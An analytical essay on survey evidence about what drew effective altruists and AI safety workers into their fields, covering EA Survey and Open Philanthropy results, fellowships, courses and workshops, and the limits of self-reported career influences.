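Effective altruists differ much more in what they say drew them in than in how they first heard of the ideas. The 2024 report divides respondents into those at levels 4 and 5 of the engagement scale and those at level 3 or below.

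| 2024 | High engagement | Low engagement |
|---|---|---|
| First heard from a personal contact | 19.9% | 15.6% |
| First heard from an EA group | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| First heard from 80,000 Hours | 13.9% | 18.2% |
| Personal contact important for involvement | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| EA group important for involvement | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| EA Global important for involvement | 24.9% | 3.3% |
| 80,000 Hours important for involvement | 62.1% | 55.8% |
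| GiveWell important for involvement | 30.9% | 38.2% |

The small differences in engagement between people who first heard of effective altruism from different sources may be due in large part to when they joined. Newer members tend to be less engaged, so a source that has recruited heavily in recent years will seem to attract less committed people. In a regression on its 2019 survey data, Rethink Priorities found that where people first heard of effective altruism did not significantly predict their engagement. This is some evidence against the worry that advertising or podcasts fill a movement with people who don't care much, although such people could still join and leave between surveys.

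The differences in involvement are too large to dismiss, but their cause is unclear. Meeting other effective altruists may draw people in further. People who are already deeply involved also meet more effective altruists, and conference organizers are more likely to admit them. Causation surely runs in both directions to some extent.

A commenter on *EA Survey 2022* suspected that the result was circular, since the engagement scale gives attending an EA Global conference as an example of level 4. Moss replied that high engagement and EA Global attendance overlapped less than one might think. In the 2020 data, about 45% of highly engaged respondents had never been to EA Global, and nearly a third of those who had been were not highly engaged. Personal contacts also show one of the largest differences, although the scale doesn't mention them.

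His best argument is that highly engaged respondents named local groups as an influence much more often than EA books, even though more of them had read an EA book than had attended a group. If people simply ticked whatever they had come across, books should have come out ahead. This suggests that respondents distinguish between encountering something and being influenced by it, though they could still be mistaken about the influence.

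### What people say helped them, and what put them off

In the 2020 EA Survey, people were asked what had most helped them to have a positive impact. Rethink Priorities found that 38.7% chose personal contact with effective altruists and 37.1% chose the 80,000 Hours website, followed by GiveWell (32.1%), groups (25.6%), books (21.5%) and the 80,000 Hours podcast (20.6%). The top four were the same as for the question about involvement. This may mean that the same things matter for both, or that people didn't distinguish much between the two questions.

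When the survey asked respondents what had harmed their involvement, 57.5% chose none of the listed factors. The most commonly chosen factors were personal contact (13.2% of respondents) and 80,000 Hours (9.6%), which were also the two most commonly chosen as having helped.

The simplest explanation is that nearly everyone in effective altruism has met other effective altruists and read something by 80,000 Hours, so these two have had more chances to help people and to annoy them. Exposure can't be the whole explanation, because many people receive the EA Newsletter but few named it on either question. GiveWell was among the most popular answers to the positive question but almost absent from answers to the negative one. A list of recommended charities gives people less to resent than an argument with a friend or a rejection by a career adviser.

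More engaged respondents were more likely to name personal contacts, LessWrong and the EA Forum as harmful. Less engaged respondents were more likely to say that nothing on the list had harmed them, presumably because they had come across less of it.

A third question in the same edition is better suited to weighing help against harm. Respondents rated how each factor had affected their chances of staying engaged over the previous year, from 1 (a lot less likely) to 7 (a lot more likely), or said that they had no significant interaction with it. For every factor, fewer than 15% of those who had interacted with it said that it had made them less likely to stay. But like Open Philanthropy's survey, this one mostly misses people who were put off entirely. People also avoid what they expect to dislike, so a conference that pleased nearly everyone who chose to attend might not have pleased those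 who stayed away.

The same edition also suggests that a program can be very good at informing people's plans but nearly useless for helping them make connections, or the reverse. When asked what had changed their mind or taught them something important about their path to impact, respondents named 80,000 Hours far more often than anything else. For valuable new connections, personal contacts and groups led by a wide margin.

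In the 2024 edition, 60.9% of highly engaged respondents said personal contact had helped them have an impact over the previous year, 35.7% named the EA Global and EAGx conferences, and 31.9% named 80,000 Hours.

### How many of these people work on AI safety

All of this describes effective altruists in general. When the 2019 edition asked people which cause they were working on, risks from AI came second, behind improving rationality, decision-making and science. Experience is a firmer measure. Of the 1,206 people who answered a question about it, 13 (about 1%) had at least three years of work or graduate study in technical AI safety, and 103 had that much experience in machine learning.

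The count of 13 AI safety workers is certainly too low, since it leaves out newer researchers and people in AI policy. But with only 13 experienced technical researchers, that group can have had little effect on the headline percentages. If all 13 had credited LessWrong, the overall results would hardly have changed.

None of the reports on how people get involved, from 2018 to 2024, gives separate results for people working on AI safety. The reports compare entry years, levels of engagement and, in most editions, gender and race. Rethink Priorities could produce results for AI safety workers on request, but with only 13 experienced researchers they would be very imprecise. If 6 of the 13 had named 80,000 Hours, the 95% interval for the share naming it would run from 23% to 71%. Including everyone who said they were working on risks from AI would improve precision, and combining several editions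 would improve it more, provided nobody was counted twice.

Engagement is a poor substitute for such a breakdown, because a highly engaged effective altruist may run an animal charity. First contact is also a poor guide, since many people change their minds about what to work on. In analyses of earlier editions, about 60% of longtermists had previously prioritized a different cause. Someone who joined to help buy malaria nets might have been unconvinced by the argument about AI for years before taking a job because of it.

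That history is one reason some effective altruists worried when 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AI. A critic argued that people who would once have come for global health and later moved to AI safety might now see the website and leave. Staff at 80,000 Hours expected to bring somewhat fewer people into effective altruism but thought the change could attract others already interested in AI. Moss guessed that the number of people first hearing of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours would fall by less than 30% by the next survey, partly because about half of those it had recruited had found it without active outreach.

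## What AI safety workers in particular report

Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey sampled a group closer to AI safety workers than the EA Survey did. It was also late enough to include people who had entered the field through programs that didn't exist in 2020. Its main published results are in one table in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post written to persuade more people to run such programs.

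### The 2023 survey

The 329 respondents included lab employees, researchers, staff of field-building organizations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. Open Philanthropy found them in what Asya calls an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organizations. In 2020, it had excluded from its results the people whom 80,000 Hours and CFAR wanted to study.

Taking names from programs can raise those programs' scores a lot. Suppose a network of student groups supplied 40 of the 329 names, and 30 of those people credited a university group. Without those 40 people, the share crediting a university group would fall from 25% to 18%. Asya says her team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data, but the table gives uncorrected counts. She doesn't report how many people the team invited, so outsiders can't calculate a response rate.

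The published results come from only one of the survey's questions, an open-ended one that asked respondents for four influences on their careers. Some wrote "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Staff sorted the answers by hand into categories that Asya describes as somewhat subjective.

| Influence | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
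| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" | 22 | 7% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing; Open Philanthropy | 14 each | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing; Toby Ord's writing | 12 each | 4% |
| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |
| Redwood Research; FHI; Scott Alexander's writing | 9 each | 3% |
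| FTX Future Fund; ESPR; GCP | 7 each | 2% |
| CEA; MATS; Atlas Fellowship | 6 each | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (online); Cold Takes; Global Priorities Institute; Rethink Priorities | 5 each | 2% |

Redwood Research is an AI safety lab, and seven of the nine people counted under it named one of its training bootcamps. The FTX Future Fund was a grantmaker that closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. ESPR is a summer program on rationality for teenagers, GCP (the Global Challenges Project) runs workshops for students, and the Atlas Fellowship was for high school students. Cold Takes is a blog by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Asya doesn't define "broad group", which may cover city groups or answers too vague to place.

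Her headline figure is that 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization that her team was funding. The share of the credit due to those programs could be much lower, because each person had four chances to name one. If every answer had the same independent chance *p* of being a funded program, 60% of people would name at least one when 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.6, or when *p* is about 20%. The headline figure is therefore consistent with about four-fifths of the answers going to something else.

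The table supports the same conclusion. If each of the 329 people had given four answers, there would be 1,316 answers, and the table's categories account for 426 of them, or 32%. The other answers were partners, temperaments, individual mentors, or programs that too few people named to be listed.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that over 60% of several hundred people "in the field" cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. This figure probably comes from the 2023 survey, but the article doesn't mention that some respondents weren't yet working on these risks and that some worked on risks other than AI. 80,000 Hours is the second most credited item in the table, and the funder pays for its work.

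Asya gives no figures for AI safety workers alone, and the totals are very weak evidence about them. If 230 of the 329 respondents worked on AI, the share of them who credited a university group could be anything from zero to 36%, depending on how many of the 82 people who named one worked on AI. Neither extreme is plausible, though the share is also unlikely to be exactly the same for AI workers as for other respondents. Someone who works on pandemics is unlikely to list a machine learning bootcamp, so AI workers probably credited the AI programs in the table somewhat more often than the overall percentages suggest.

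The post leaves out the written answers, which Asya says she can't share. It also gives no results from the other questions, no weighted scores and nothing on harmful influences, so readers can't tell from the 2023 results whether a program that helped many people also discouraged some.

### What changed since 2020

Only one of Open Philanthropy's 2020 questions, the one about top factors, closely matches the published 2023 question. The 2020 results are mostly ranks or tiers, so the comparison is rough.

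| Influence | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Local and university groups | Well ahead of every other named influence | University groups first, with 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | Top tier | Second, with 20% |
| CEA and its conferences | Third, with under 7.4% of respondents | Conferences third, with 12%; CEA itself 2% |
| CFAR | Fourth | Not in the table |
| FHI | Fifth | Tied for 13th, with 3% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | Top tier | Fourth, with 11% |
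| Singer's writing | Top tier | Tied for 8th, with 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | Top tier | Tied for 10th, with 4% |
| OpenAI | High only in weighted results | Not in the table |

(The 2020 ranks for CEA, CFAR and FHI are by unweighted share of top-factor listings. The tiers combine all the 2020 measures.)

Student groups and 80,000 Hours led the unaided answers in both surveys, even though the second had 50% more respondents and mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022. This agreement is some evidence that the 2020 result didn't just reflect whom the advisers happened to know. The evidence is weaker because field-building organizations helped the funder find its 2023 respondents, and because we don't know how many people took both surveys.

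People seem to have credited the conferences more often in the later survey. If 15 people named CEA in 2020, the most the published figure allows, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Part of the gap may also come from a difference in counting, because in 2020 Open Philanthropy split the credit when an answer named two things.

CFAR and FHI both ranked lower than they had in 2020. CFAR is missing from Asya's table of commonly named influences, whose smallest entries have five respondents, so it probably had fewer than five, unless the staff sorted its programs under another heading. FHI was in its last years and may have been reaching fewer newcomers. A funder who used the 2020 ranking to choose grants for 2023 would still have done well with student groups and career advice but would have overrated CFAR and FHI.

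In 2023, far more people named Yudkowsky's writing than any other writer's. Three times as many named it as named Bostrom's, though both were in the top tier in 2020. Ord's *The Precipice* came out only months before the 2020 survey, so it had little time to change the careers of people whom advisers already knew. By 2023, Ord's writing had risen to the same level as Bostrom's.

No large AI company, including OpenAI, appears in the 2023 table. This may be because the table counts everyone equally, without the weights that raised OpenAI's scores in 2020.

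### Introductory courses and research fellowships

AGI Safety Fundamentals is an introductory course in which small groups discuss set readings. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in 2021, grew out of it and now runs a range of courses. MATS started slightly later.

The 2020 survey closed too early for anyone to credit either program, or Redwood's bootcamps.

By 2023 the new programs had begun to appear in the answers, with five respondents naming the online course and six naming MATS. The 95% interval is about 0.7% to 3.5% for the course and 0.8% to 3.9% for MATS, so the counts are too small to rank the two against each other or against a blog.

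These low figures are poor evidence that the programs had little effect. The delay that kept newer programs from showing up in 2020 still applied, and the first people to take the course had only had about two years to find a job in the field. MATS was also small at first. According to 80,000 Hours, it began as a part-time project run by Stanford students.

The table may also understate the influence of courses, because people who took one through a group may credit the group instead. Its entry is for "AGISF online", but many student groups ran the same curriculum in person. Adam Kaufman, who now works at Redwood, joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club. When Asya asked him what had mattered most, he credited the club and the people in it. Coders would have counted that answer under university groups. If his experience is typical, some of the 82 people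 who named a university group had taken the course there.

Asya collected nine people's histories for the post, including Kaufman's, and admits she cherry-picked them. At least five of the nine work at Coefficient Giving or have led or worked for a project it funds, and three were students at Harvard. Their accounts illustrate what the one-word answers in the survey might mean, but can't show how common each route is.

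Three of the nine went through MATS. All three had become interested in AI safety years before they applied, and in their accounts the fellowship helped them get a job or start an organization. Marius Hobbhahn was given *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 and studied machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. He joined MATS in early 2023, concluded that nobody was testing AI systems for deceptive behavior, and founded Apollo Research to do it. He says Apollo wouldn't exist without the program, which gave him time to develop a research plan and find his first colleagues. MATS led Kaufman to a job at Redwood, where he had done his research placement.

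Ryan ranked seven influences. His student group came first because it introduced him to AI safety and to people whose values he shared. *The Precipice* was second and the Berkeley workshop third. He now runs MATS, but he ranked its online reading group fifth and its research phase last. He did not list the introductory course.

People who went into AI policy also say fellowships helped them. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, first became interested by arguing with friends from Oxford's EA group. Brewer then did a summer fellowship, followed by a second one at GovAI, which studies how to govern AI. Brewer found the second more helpful, mainly for the people met there and the time to form independent views. Julian Hazell, a colleague of Brewer's who wasn't one of the nine, thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a grant and the GovAI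 fellowship got him there much faster.

Both kinds of program have grown a great deal since 2023. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time jobs in AI safety. In the same article, it estimates that the whole field had "over a thousand" full-time workers in 2025. Unless the field grew very quickly afterward or the two figures are based on different definitions of an AI safety job, most people in the field would have taken a BlueDot course. The nearly 1,000 include everyone who took a course and later had a job in AI safety, whether or not the course helped them get it.

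Two field-building organizations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and about 300 through other fellowships. 80,000 Hours thinks over a thousand people worked in the field full time a year earlier, so the fellows may outnumber them. A repeat of the 2023 survey should therefore find far more than 2% of respondents naming a fellowship, because many more of them will have attended one.

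Employers already treat these programs as the normal way into the field. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague asked 38 people who run AI safety organizations about hiring, including how newcomers could prepare for a job. The leaders mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS, and then fellowships at GovAI, ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal. Two years earlier, only five survey respondents had credited BlueDot's original course, but they were answering a different question. An employer can recommend a course because it is open to almost anyone and teaches the basics quickly, even if few of the employer's staff started there.

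### Workshops, conferences and career advice

Like the new courses, each small workshop reaches too few people to show up in a table. Two of the most dramatic accounts Asya collected involve workshops that the table doesn't list.

Max Nadeau, a Harvard student who already thought human-level AI was coming, went to a retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022. He calls his attendance "extremely random". A researcher he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He stayed six weeks instead of the three days he had planned. The work led to an internship and later to a job at Coefficient Giving.

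Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, had done some work for EA groups before he attended Icecone, the Berkeley workshop that Ryan also attended. He came away convinced that AI risk was serious and that he should do something about it. The amount the organizers spent on each person helped persuade him, because he took it as a sign that they wanted him in particular.

In the 2023 table, the smaller programs (ESPR, GCP, the Redwood bootcamps, MATS, the Atlas Fellowship and the online course) have 38 mentions combined, the same number as the EA Global and EAGx conferences. Adding retreats like Nadeau's would raise the programs' total. The gap between conferences and intensive programs in the individual rows may exist mostly because the programs are split among more names, so a funder who looked only at those rows could overestimate how much more conferences matter.

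Asya thinks programs and events often work by getting people to seriously consider changing careers after they have read about the subject online for a long time, though she calls this speculation based on anecdotes. She also thinks much of their value comes from letting newcomers talk to people who already do the work, ideally one-on-one. The nine accounts fit this fairly well. Kaufman believes he might not have his current job if he hadn't talked to Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, in a hot tub at a student retreat.

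Career advice can work similarly. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had known about AI safety since he was 14 but expected to go into finance. In his second year at Cambridge he had a call with 80,000 Hours. The adviser persuaded him that he didn't need to be sure about AI safety before trying it, and introduced him to people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't had the nerve to ask for help. After graduating he did three internships in a row and then took a job at Anthropic, which he says settled the matter.

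His history also shows why 80,000 Hours' 20% is hard to interpret. Nanda credits 80,000 Hours, Yudkowsky's novel, ESPR, the Cambridge group and his mentor at Anthropic. With a limit of four, he would have had to leave something out, which might or might not have been 80,000 Hours.

Respondents mention grants less often in the 2023 results. Only 14 named Open Philanthropy and seven named the FTX Future Fund, though grants are easy to forget when a survey doesn't list them. Hobbhahn says a personal grant mattered to him because it removed his worries about money and career stability, and because someone had been willing to bet on him.

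### Smaller surveys of people in the field

Several smaller surveys went to people in or near AI safety. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, by AE Studio, covers the largest. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* examines responses collected by AGI Safety Fundamentals and AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, surveyed experts before the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of EA leaders.

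| Survey | Respondents | How organizers reached them | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio | About 125 alignment researchers, plus about 250 effective altruists outside technical alignment | Posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum | Personality, moral values, views on the field |
| AI Safety Support, early 2021 | 120 on the best-answered question (89 in industry, 31 in academia) | Spread as widely as possible | What information or help people lacked; why they weren't working on AI safety |
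| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 61 | Announcement on LessWrong | Next steps after the course |
| Meta Coordination Forum, 2023 | 19 of 54 invited | Direct invitation | Which skills the field lacked; its relationship to EA; what infrastructure it needed |

The published results from these surveys don't cover how respondents entered the field, but they contain a few facts that help in interpreting the surveys that included this question.

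The most useful survey data come from AE Studio, because its two samples let us compare alignment researchers with other effective altruists. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers, compared with about two to one among the others. Most of the researchers were under 30, while most of the others were over 30. About 55% of the researchers called themselves politically progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of the others. Results for effective altruists in general may therefore not apply to alignment researchers.

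The gender gap alone makes little difference, though. Going by the 2024 EA Survey's separate figures for men and women, LessWrong would be important for 19.6% of a group with two men for every woman and 22.5% of a group with nine men for every woman. The same change would lower the figure for personal contact from 46.3% to 44.2%. If alignment researchers took very different routes from other effective altruists, something else must explain it, perhaps their interest in computing or the websites they read as teenagers.

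AE Studio's sample also has weaknesses. The company offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response and found nearly everyone through two forums, so any question about how people entered the field would have favored those forums. Of the researchers, 18% said they led or helped lead an organization, a high share for such a young group, which suggests that some of those organizations were very small.

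In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, one of the people behind the AI Safety Support survey estimated from the timing of responses that about half the respondents had come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. This suggests that by early 2021 a single video maker could reach a large part of the people interested in joining the field. It doesn't show how many of them joined, or whether they became interested because of his videos.

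Another commenter on the same post mentioned an in-depth survey of 70 people about arguments for AI risk and summed it up as "what converted you", which is close to the question the other small surveys didn't ask. The commenter offered to share anonymized results privately.

Of the 19 experts who answered Justen and colleagues' survey, three did both technical and governance work, and the rest were evenly split between the two. The organizers warn that the answers reflect the views of experts whom experienced CEA staff know well. Most of them thought that engaging with effective altruism generally improved people's work on AI safety. Most also thought that EA organizations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA name, and that the top 20 universities should have separate groups for EA and AI safety.

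This last recommendation matters for future surveys because, if a university's EA group splits in two, students who would once have credited the EA group will credit the AI safety group, even if the same organizers run the same course. The 2023 table has only one row for university groups, so it can't show how far the split had gone.

### People who entered after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months newspapers and parliaments were discussing AI risk. People who entered the field afterward may have come by routes that hardly existed before, but none of the surveys above compares them with earlier entrants. The 2023 survey mostly captured influences from before the release, and the 2025 survey of leaders collected employers' views on what newcomers should do.

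Asya's impression is that before 2023, many more of the people now doing valuable AI safety work came through effective altruism, while now it is more common to encounter AI safety directly. Through her position, she learns a lot about people who apply for grants or join programs, but little about people who do neither.

There should be plenty of recent entrants to survey. About 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's early 2024 survey had joined within the previous two years, some shortly before ChatGPT's release and some after it. One question about how they entered the field would have produced more information on recent routes than all the published surveys contain.

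The best available evidence on the role of news and public debate comes from *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which reports on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to join the field and seven people who hire or match candidates. The professionals came from law, government, healthcare, consulting and several other areas. Five interviewees said that public discussion of AI risk was reaching people far outside the existing community at the same time as upheaval in government, charities and large technology companies was pushing experienced staff to look for new work.

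That supports the idea of a new route, but the interviewers found most of the 18 through readers of an earlier article on the same subject. The 18 were also still trying to enter the field, so their accounts may describe a route by which many people apply but few get jobs. Asya also lists two popular works on AI risk that have appeared since the 2023 survey, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but nobody has published a count of workers who credit either with bringing them into the field.

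It is harder to tell whether machine-learning degrees led people into AI safety, because a degree can prepare someone for the field without suggesting it to them. Nonlinear, an organization that supports AI safety work, interviewed researchers in the field and found that all of them had studied a STEM subject, most often computer science or mathematics, though its interviewer notes that they weren't a random sample. Of the nearly 100 AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022, only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. That figure is probably much higher now, and a student might first hear of the subject in a lecture, but no survey has measured how many safety workers did.

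There are no figures for people whose employers moved them into AI safety. An engineer at an AI company might transfer to its safety team without taking a course, and a civil servant might join a government AI institute because her department asked for volunteers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes some people who were leaving government to look for AI safety work, which is different from being given that work by the government.

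Even a good survey of recent entrants would have to account for how organizations hire. Five of the people involved in hiring told the same interviewers about screening questions that favor applicants familiar with the community, such as those who have attended its events or joined its programs. A lawyer who learned about AI risk from the news might therefore have to complete a fellowship before anyone would hire her. If asked later what mattered to her career, she could truthfully name the fellowship. The survey would miss equally capable lawyers who weren't hired because they skipped it.

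## Whether people can tell what changed their careers

Suppose a researcher reports that a workshop in 2018 brought her into AI safety. To be right, she has to remember the workshop and what she believed before it. She also has to know that the workshop, rather than the friend who took her there, changed her plans. A funder deciding whether to pay for more workshops also needs her to judge what she would be doing now if she had not gone, which is harder still.

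### Remembering what happened

People can usually say whether they attended a program, and the organizers can check the answer against an attendance list. Smaller details are more easily forgotten or left out. Many of the 2020 respondents who first found the ideas on the 80,000 Hours website didn't explain how they had reached it, and some said they didn't remember. If an advertisement sent them there, the survey didn't record it.

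Past beliefs are harder to remember than past events. Goethals and Reckman (1973), in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, asked high school students for their opinions on busing pupils to integrate schools. They then put the students in discussion groups with someone who had prepared arguments for the other side. The discussions changed the students' opinions. When asked afterward what they had originally thought, the students remembered views much closer to their new ones than their original answers had been.

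Memory can also exaggerate change. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Conway and Ross randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course didn't improve grades. But students who took it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, so they believed they had improved. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias.

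*Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* (Ross, 1989) offers an explanation for both errors. People work out what they used to be like by starting from how they are now and considering whether they are likely to have changed. Someone who thinks her values are stable will remember having always held them, while someone who has just finished a course expects it to have had an effect.

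Either error could affect the career surveys. A student who was already half convinced about AI risk when he joined a reading group may remember arriving as a skeptic and give the group too much credit. A student whom a group persuaded slowly may feel that she was always concerned about AI risk, and list "generally altruistic mindset" instead of the group. Nobody knows which error is more common among the respondents, so it isn't safe to assume that self-reports overstate the influence of programs.

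### Knowing what it caused

The best-known critique of this kind of self-report is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. In another study, students who had memorized the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was well known, or that their mothers used it.

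Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked why they did something name whatever seems a plausible cause of that sort of behavior, rather than finding the real cause by introspection. Their evidence is that people who only heard an experiment described often gave the same explanations as those who had taken part. Nisbett and Wilson still expect people to be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, because a reasonable guess will then identify it.

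Career influences are mostly noticeable and plausible, so this research is less worrying for the surveys than it first appears. A two-week bootcamp is easier to notice than the position of a stocking on a table, and a more plausible influence. But respondents will credit a noticeable, plausible influence whether or not it had any effect. People in this community commonly believe that 80,000 Hours changes careers and that student groups draw people in. A respondent who had dealt with both, and couldn't remember what had moved her, could give a sensible answer from those beliefs alone.

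The list of 34 influences had no serious gap, which could mean that Open Philanthropy's staff knew what worked, or that staff and respondents had the same theory of what works. A shared belief that groups matter more than books could also explain why Moss found that respondents credited groups more often, although more of them had read the books.

Researchers could inexpensively test whether respondents can tell what changed their careers. They could show other people in the field a respondent's résumé and a list of the programs she attended, and ask them to guess her top four factors. If their guesses matched her answers about as closely as her own answers a year later did, her testimony would add little to what an informed outsider could infer.

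#### Liking and vividness

Respondents can easily confuse liking an organization with having been helped by it, because people tend to like what helped them. But someone can enjoy a podcast for years without it changing their career, or change careers because of an unpleasant hour with a blunt adviser.

A smaller risk is that respondents misunderstand the question. The 2020 EA Survey asked what had the largest influence on people's ability to have a positive impact, and some respondents might have included bad influences. Rethink Priorities couldn't rule this out but thought few had done so, because the next question made the intended meaning clear and no comments suggested that anyone had misread it.

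Surveys can also favor vivid events over gradual changes, which stand out less. Open Philanthropy asked respondents to brainstorm what "stands out" about their teenage years and the years since, and its examples included a friend's remark, a particular book, and a particular event or program. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the summary of Adam Kaufman's history says he grew more convinced that AI risk was urgent as language models kept getting smarter. That may have mattered as much as anything he attended, but it happened over years rather than at a particular event, and when asked what had mattered most, he named the club and its people.

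Rose considers almost the opposite worry, that people exaggerate subtle influences. A respondent might write that a literature class made her more empathetic, when a large and obvious influence accounted for nearly all of the change. If so, the lists of top factors deserve more trust than the scores that add up many small effects, though Rose isn't sure how far to accept this view. The same person might make both mistakes, inventing a role for the literature class and overlooking three years of dinner conversations. A strict limit of four factors helps keep respondents from listing exaggerated influences, but it doesn't help them notice the ones they overlook.

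#### The case for trusting self-report

Smith and Miller (1978) soon disputed Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. They argued that researchers should ask when people can report on their mental processes, rather than whether they can. They also objected that many of the experiments hid the cause from participants by design, because it could be seen only by comparing groups and each participant had seen only their own.

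*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that people can report fairly well on what they are thinking about during a task or just afterward. Their reports become less reliable when they answer long after the fact, or when a question asks for reasons they never consciously considered and so have to infer.

Most people think hard about whether to leave a doctorate for an AI safety job. They make lists, ask friends and explain themselves in application forms, so they are conscious of some of their reasons at the time. Someone who took a job because a grant covered his rent probably knows that. But Open Philanthropy asked about influences that were mostly two to five years old, which makes the answers less reliable. By then respondents had told their stories many times, often to people with similar stories, and may have been remembering the last telling rather than the events.

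A program could record applicants' plans and beliefs before they start, so that they don't have to reconstruct them from memory later. Open Philanthropy could also compare the answers of anyone who took both its surveys. If someone credited a student group in 2020 for something that happened in 2016, but didn't mention the group in 2023, either something more influential had happened since or their account of 2016 had changed.

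### Answering a funder who can see your name

Because Open Philanthropy could see who wrote each answer, respondents who might want its money had a reason to be polite. The survey did link to a separate form for anonymous comments, and Rose judged the responses highly honest and well thought through. But even in a thoughtful answer, a polite exaggeration can be hard to tell from the truth, especially for the funder.

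In 2023, when respondents had to think of four influences themselves, only 4% named the funder. Anyone who wanted to flatter the funder could have used one of the four spaces to name it, so those answers probably contained little direct flattery.

Open Philanthropy advises ignoring its own ranking, but that doesn't correct for politeness toward its grantees. A respondent who hopes for a grant might praise a workshop the funder pays for, or not mention that it bored her. Respondents who don't need the money might also be kind to a workshop because they have friends on its staff. Such politeness would raise funded organizations' scores but hardly change their order, unless respondents had stronger ties to some than to others.

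An outside firm could have collected the answers and removed the names. But the funder's advisers needed to know who each respondent was to judge the value of their career, so the funder would have had to drop its respondent weights or let the firm attach them to the answers.

### What would have happened otherwise

In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked respondents to brainstorm before choosing their top factors. At the brainstorming stage, it told them that a later section would cover "counterfactuals and replaceability", and gave the example "would another event have had a similar impact if this one didn't?"

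It has published none of the answers about replaceability. Its public posts contain no count of how many top factors respondents considered replaceable and no comparison between programs, and none of its four measures accounts for replaceability. Rose left some results out of the public version because they didn't contribute to the main takeaways, and others for reasons such as privacy. People who might need the fuller version for their work can ask to discuss access. Rose doesn't specifically mention the replaceability answers.

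Answers about whether something else would have had the same effect could have changed the ranking. Suppose 30 people name a student group as a top factor and 10 name a bootcamp. If three-quarters of the 30 say something else would have had the same effect, and only one of the 10 says so, the group was irreplaceable for seven or eight people and the bootcamp for nine. The published scores would still put the group ahead by three to one.

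Even so, the answers would deserve less trust than the rest of the survey. To judge what would have happened without a student group, a respondent has to imagine other ways she might have found the field, and she has no memory of them because they never happened. Suppose she had a 30% chance each year of coming across the ideas some other way. Over four years, her chance of coming across them at least once would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. She might still sincerely say that she would never have heard of AI safety without the group.

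People can also underestimate how much something influenced their careers. Someone who now finds the case for AI safety obvious may think she would have been convinced anyway, and forget how strange it seemed when she first heard it.

People can answer narrow questions about what changed their careers more easily than broad ones. Max Nadeau almost certainly would not have got his teaching job at Redwood's bootcamp without going to the retreat. It is much less clear whether he would be working on AI today without the retreat, because he had already learned practical machine learning from a researcher he met in college. Julian Hazell similarly distinguished whether he would have reached AI governance from how soon he would have done so. A survey would probably get better answers by asking separately about the job, the field and the date than by asking a single question about replaceability.

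Asya asked her interviewees for their most important "or counterfactual" influences, which combines two questions. A doctoral program may be the most important influence on a researcher's career even if three other universities would have offered her a similar one.

### The best age to hear of the ideas

Open Philanthropy also asked respondents what the best age would have been for them to first hear of EA or EA-adjacent ideas, and let them decide what "best" meant. Of the 217 respondents, 82% answered. The mean and median answers were both about 16, around four years younger than the average age at which respondents actually first heard of them.

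The figure is less precise than it looks because people answered in words, which Rose converted to numbers. Rose recorded "in high school" as 16 and counted six people who said something like "the earlier the better" as 12. Leaving out those six raises the mean to 16.3 and the median to 16.5. Three respondents said the best age would have been zero.

Many respondents wished they had known about effective altruism before university, because it would have affected what they studied. Some would have liked to finish their soul-searching before they got there. Others said they were already interested in ethics before 16, and a few had been disappointed at that age by how little conventional charity achieved. Only five people wished they had heard about effective altruism two to four years later than they did, and three of them had first heard about it at 18 or younger.

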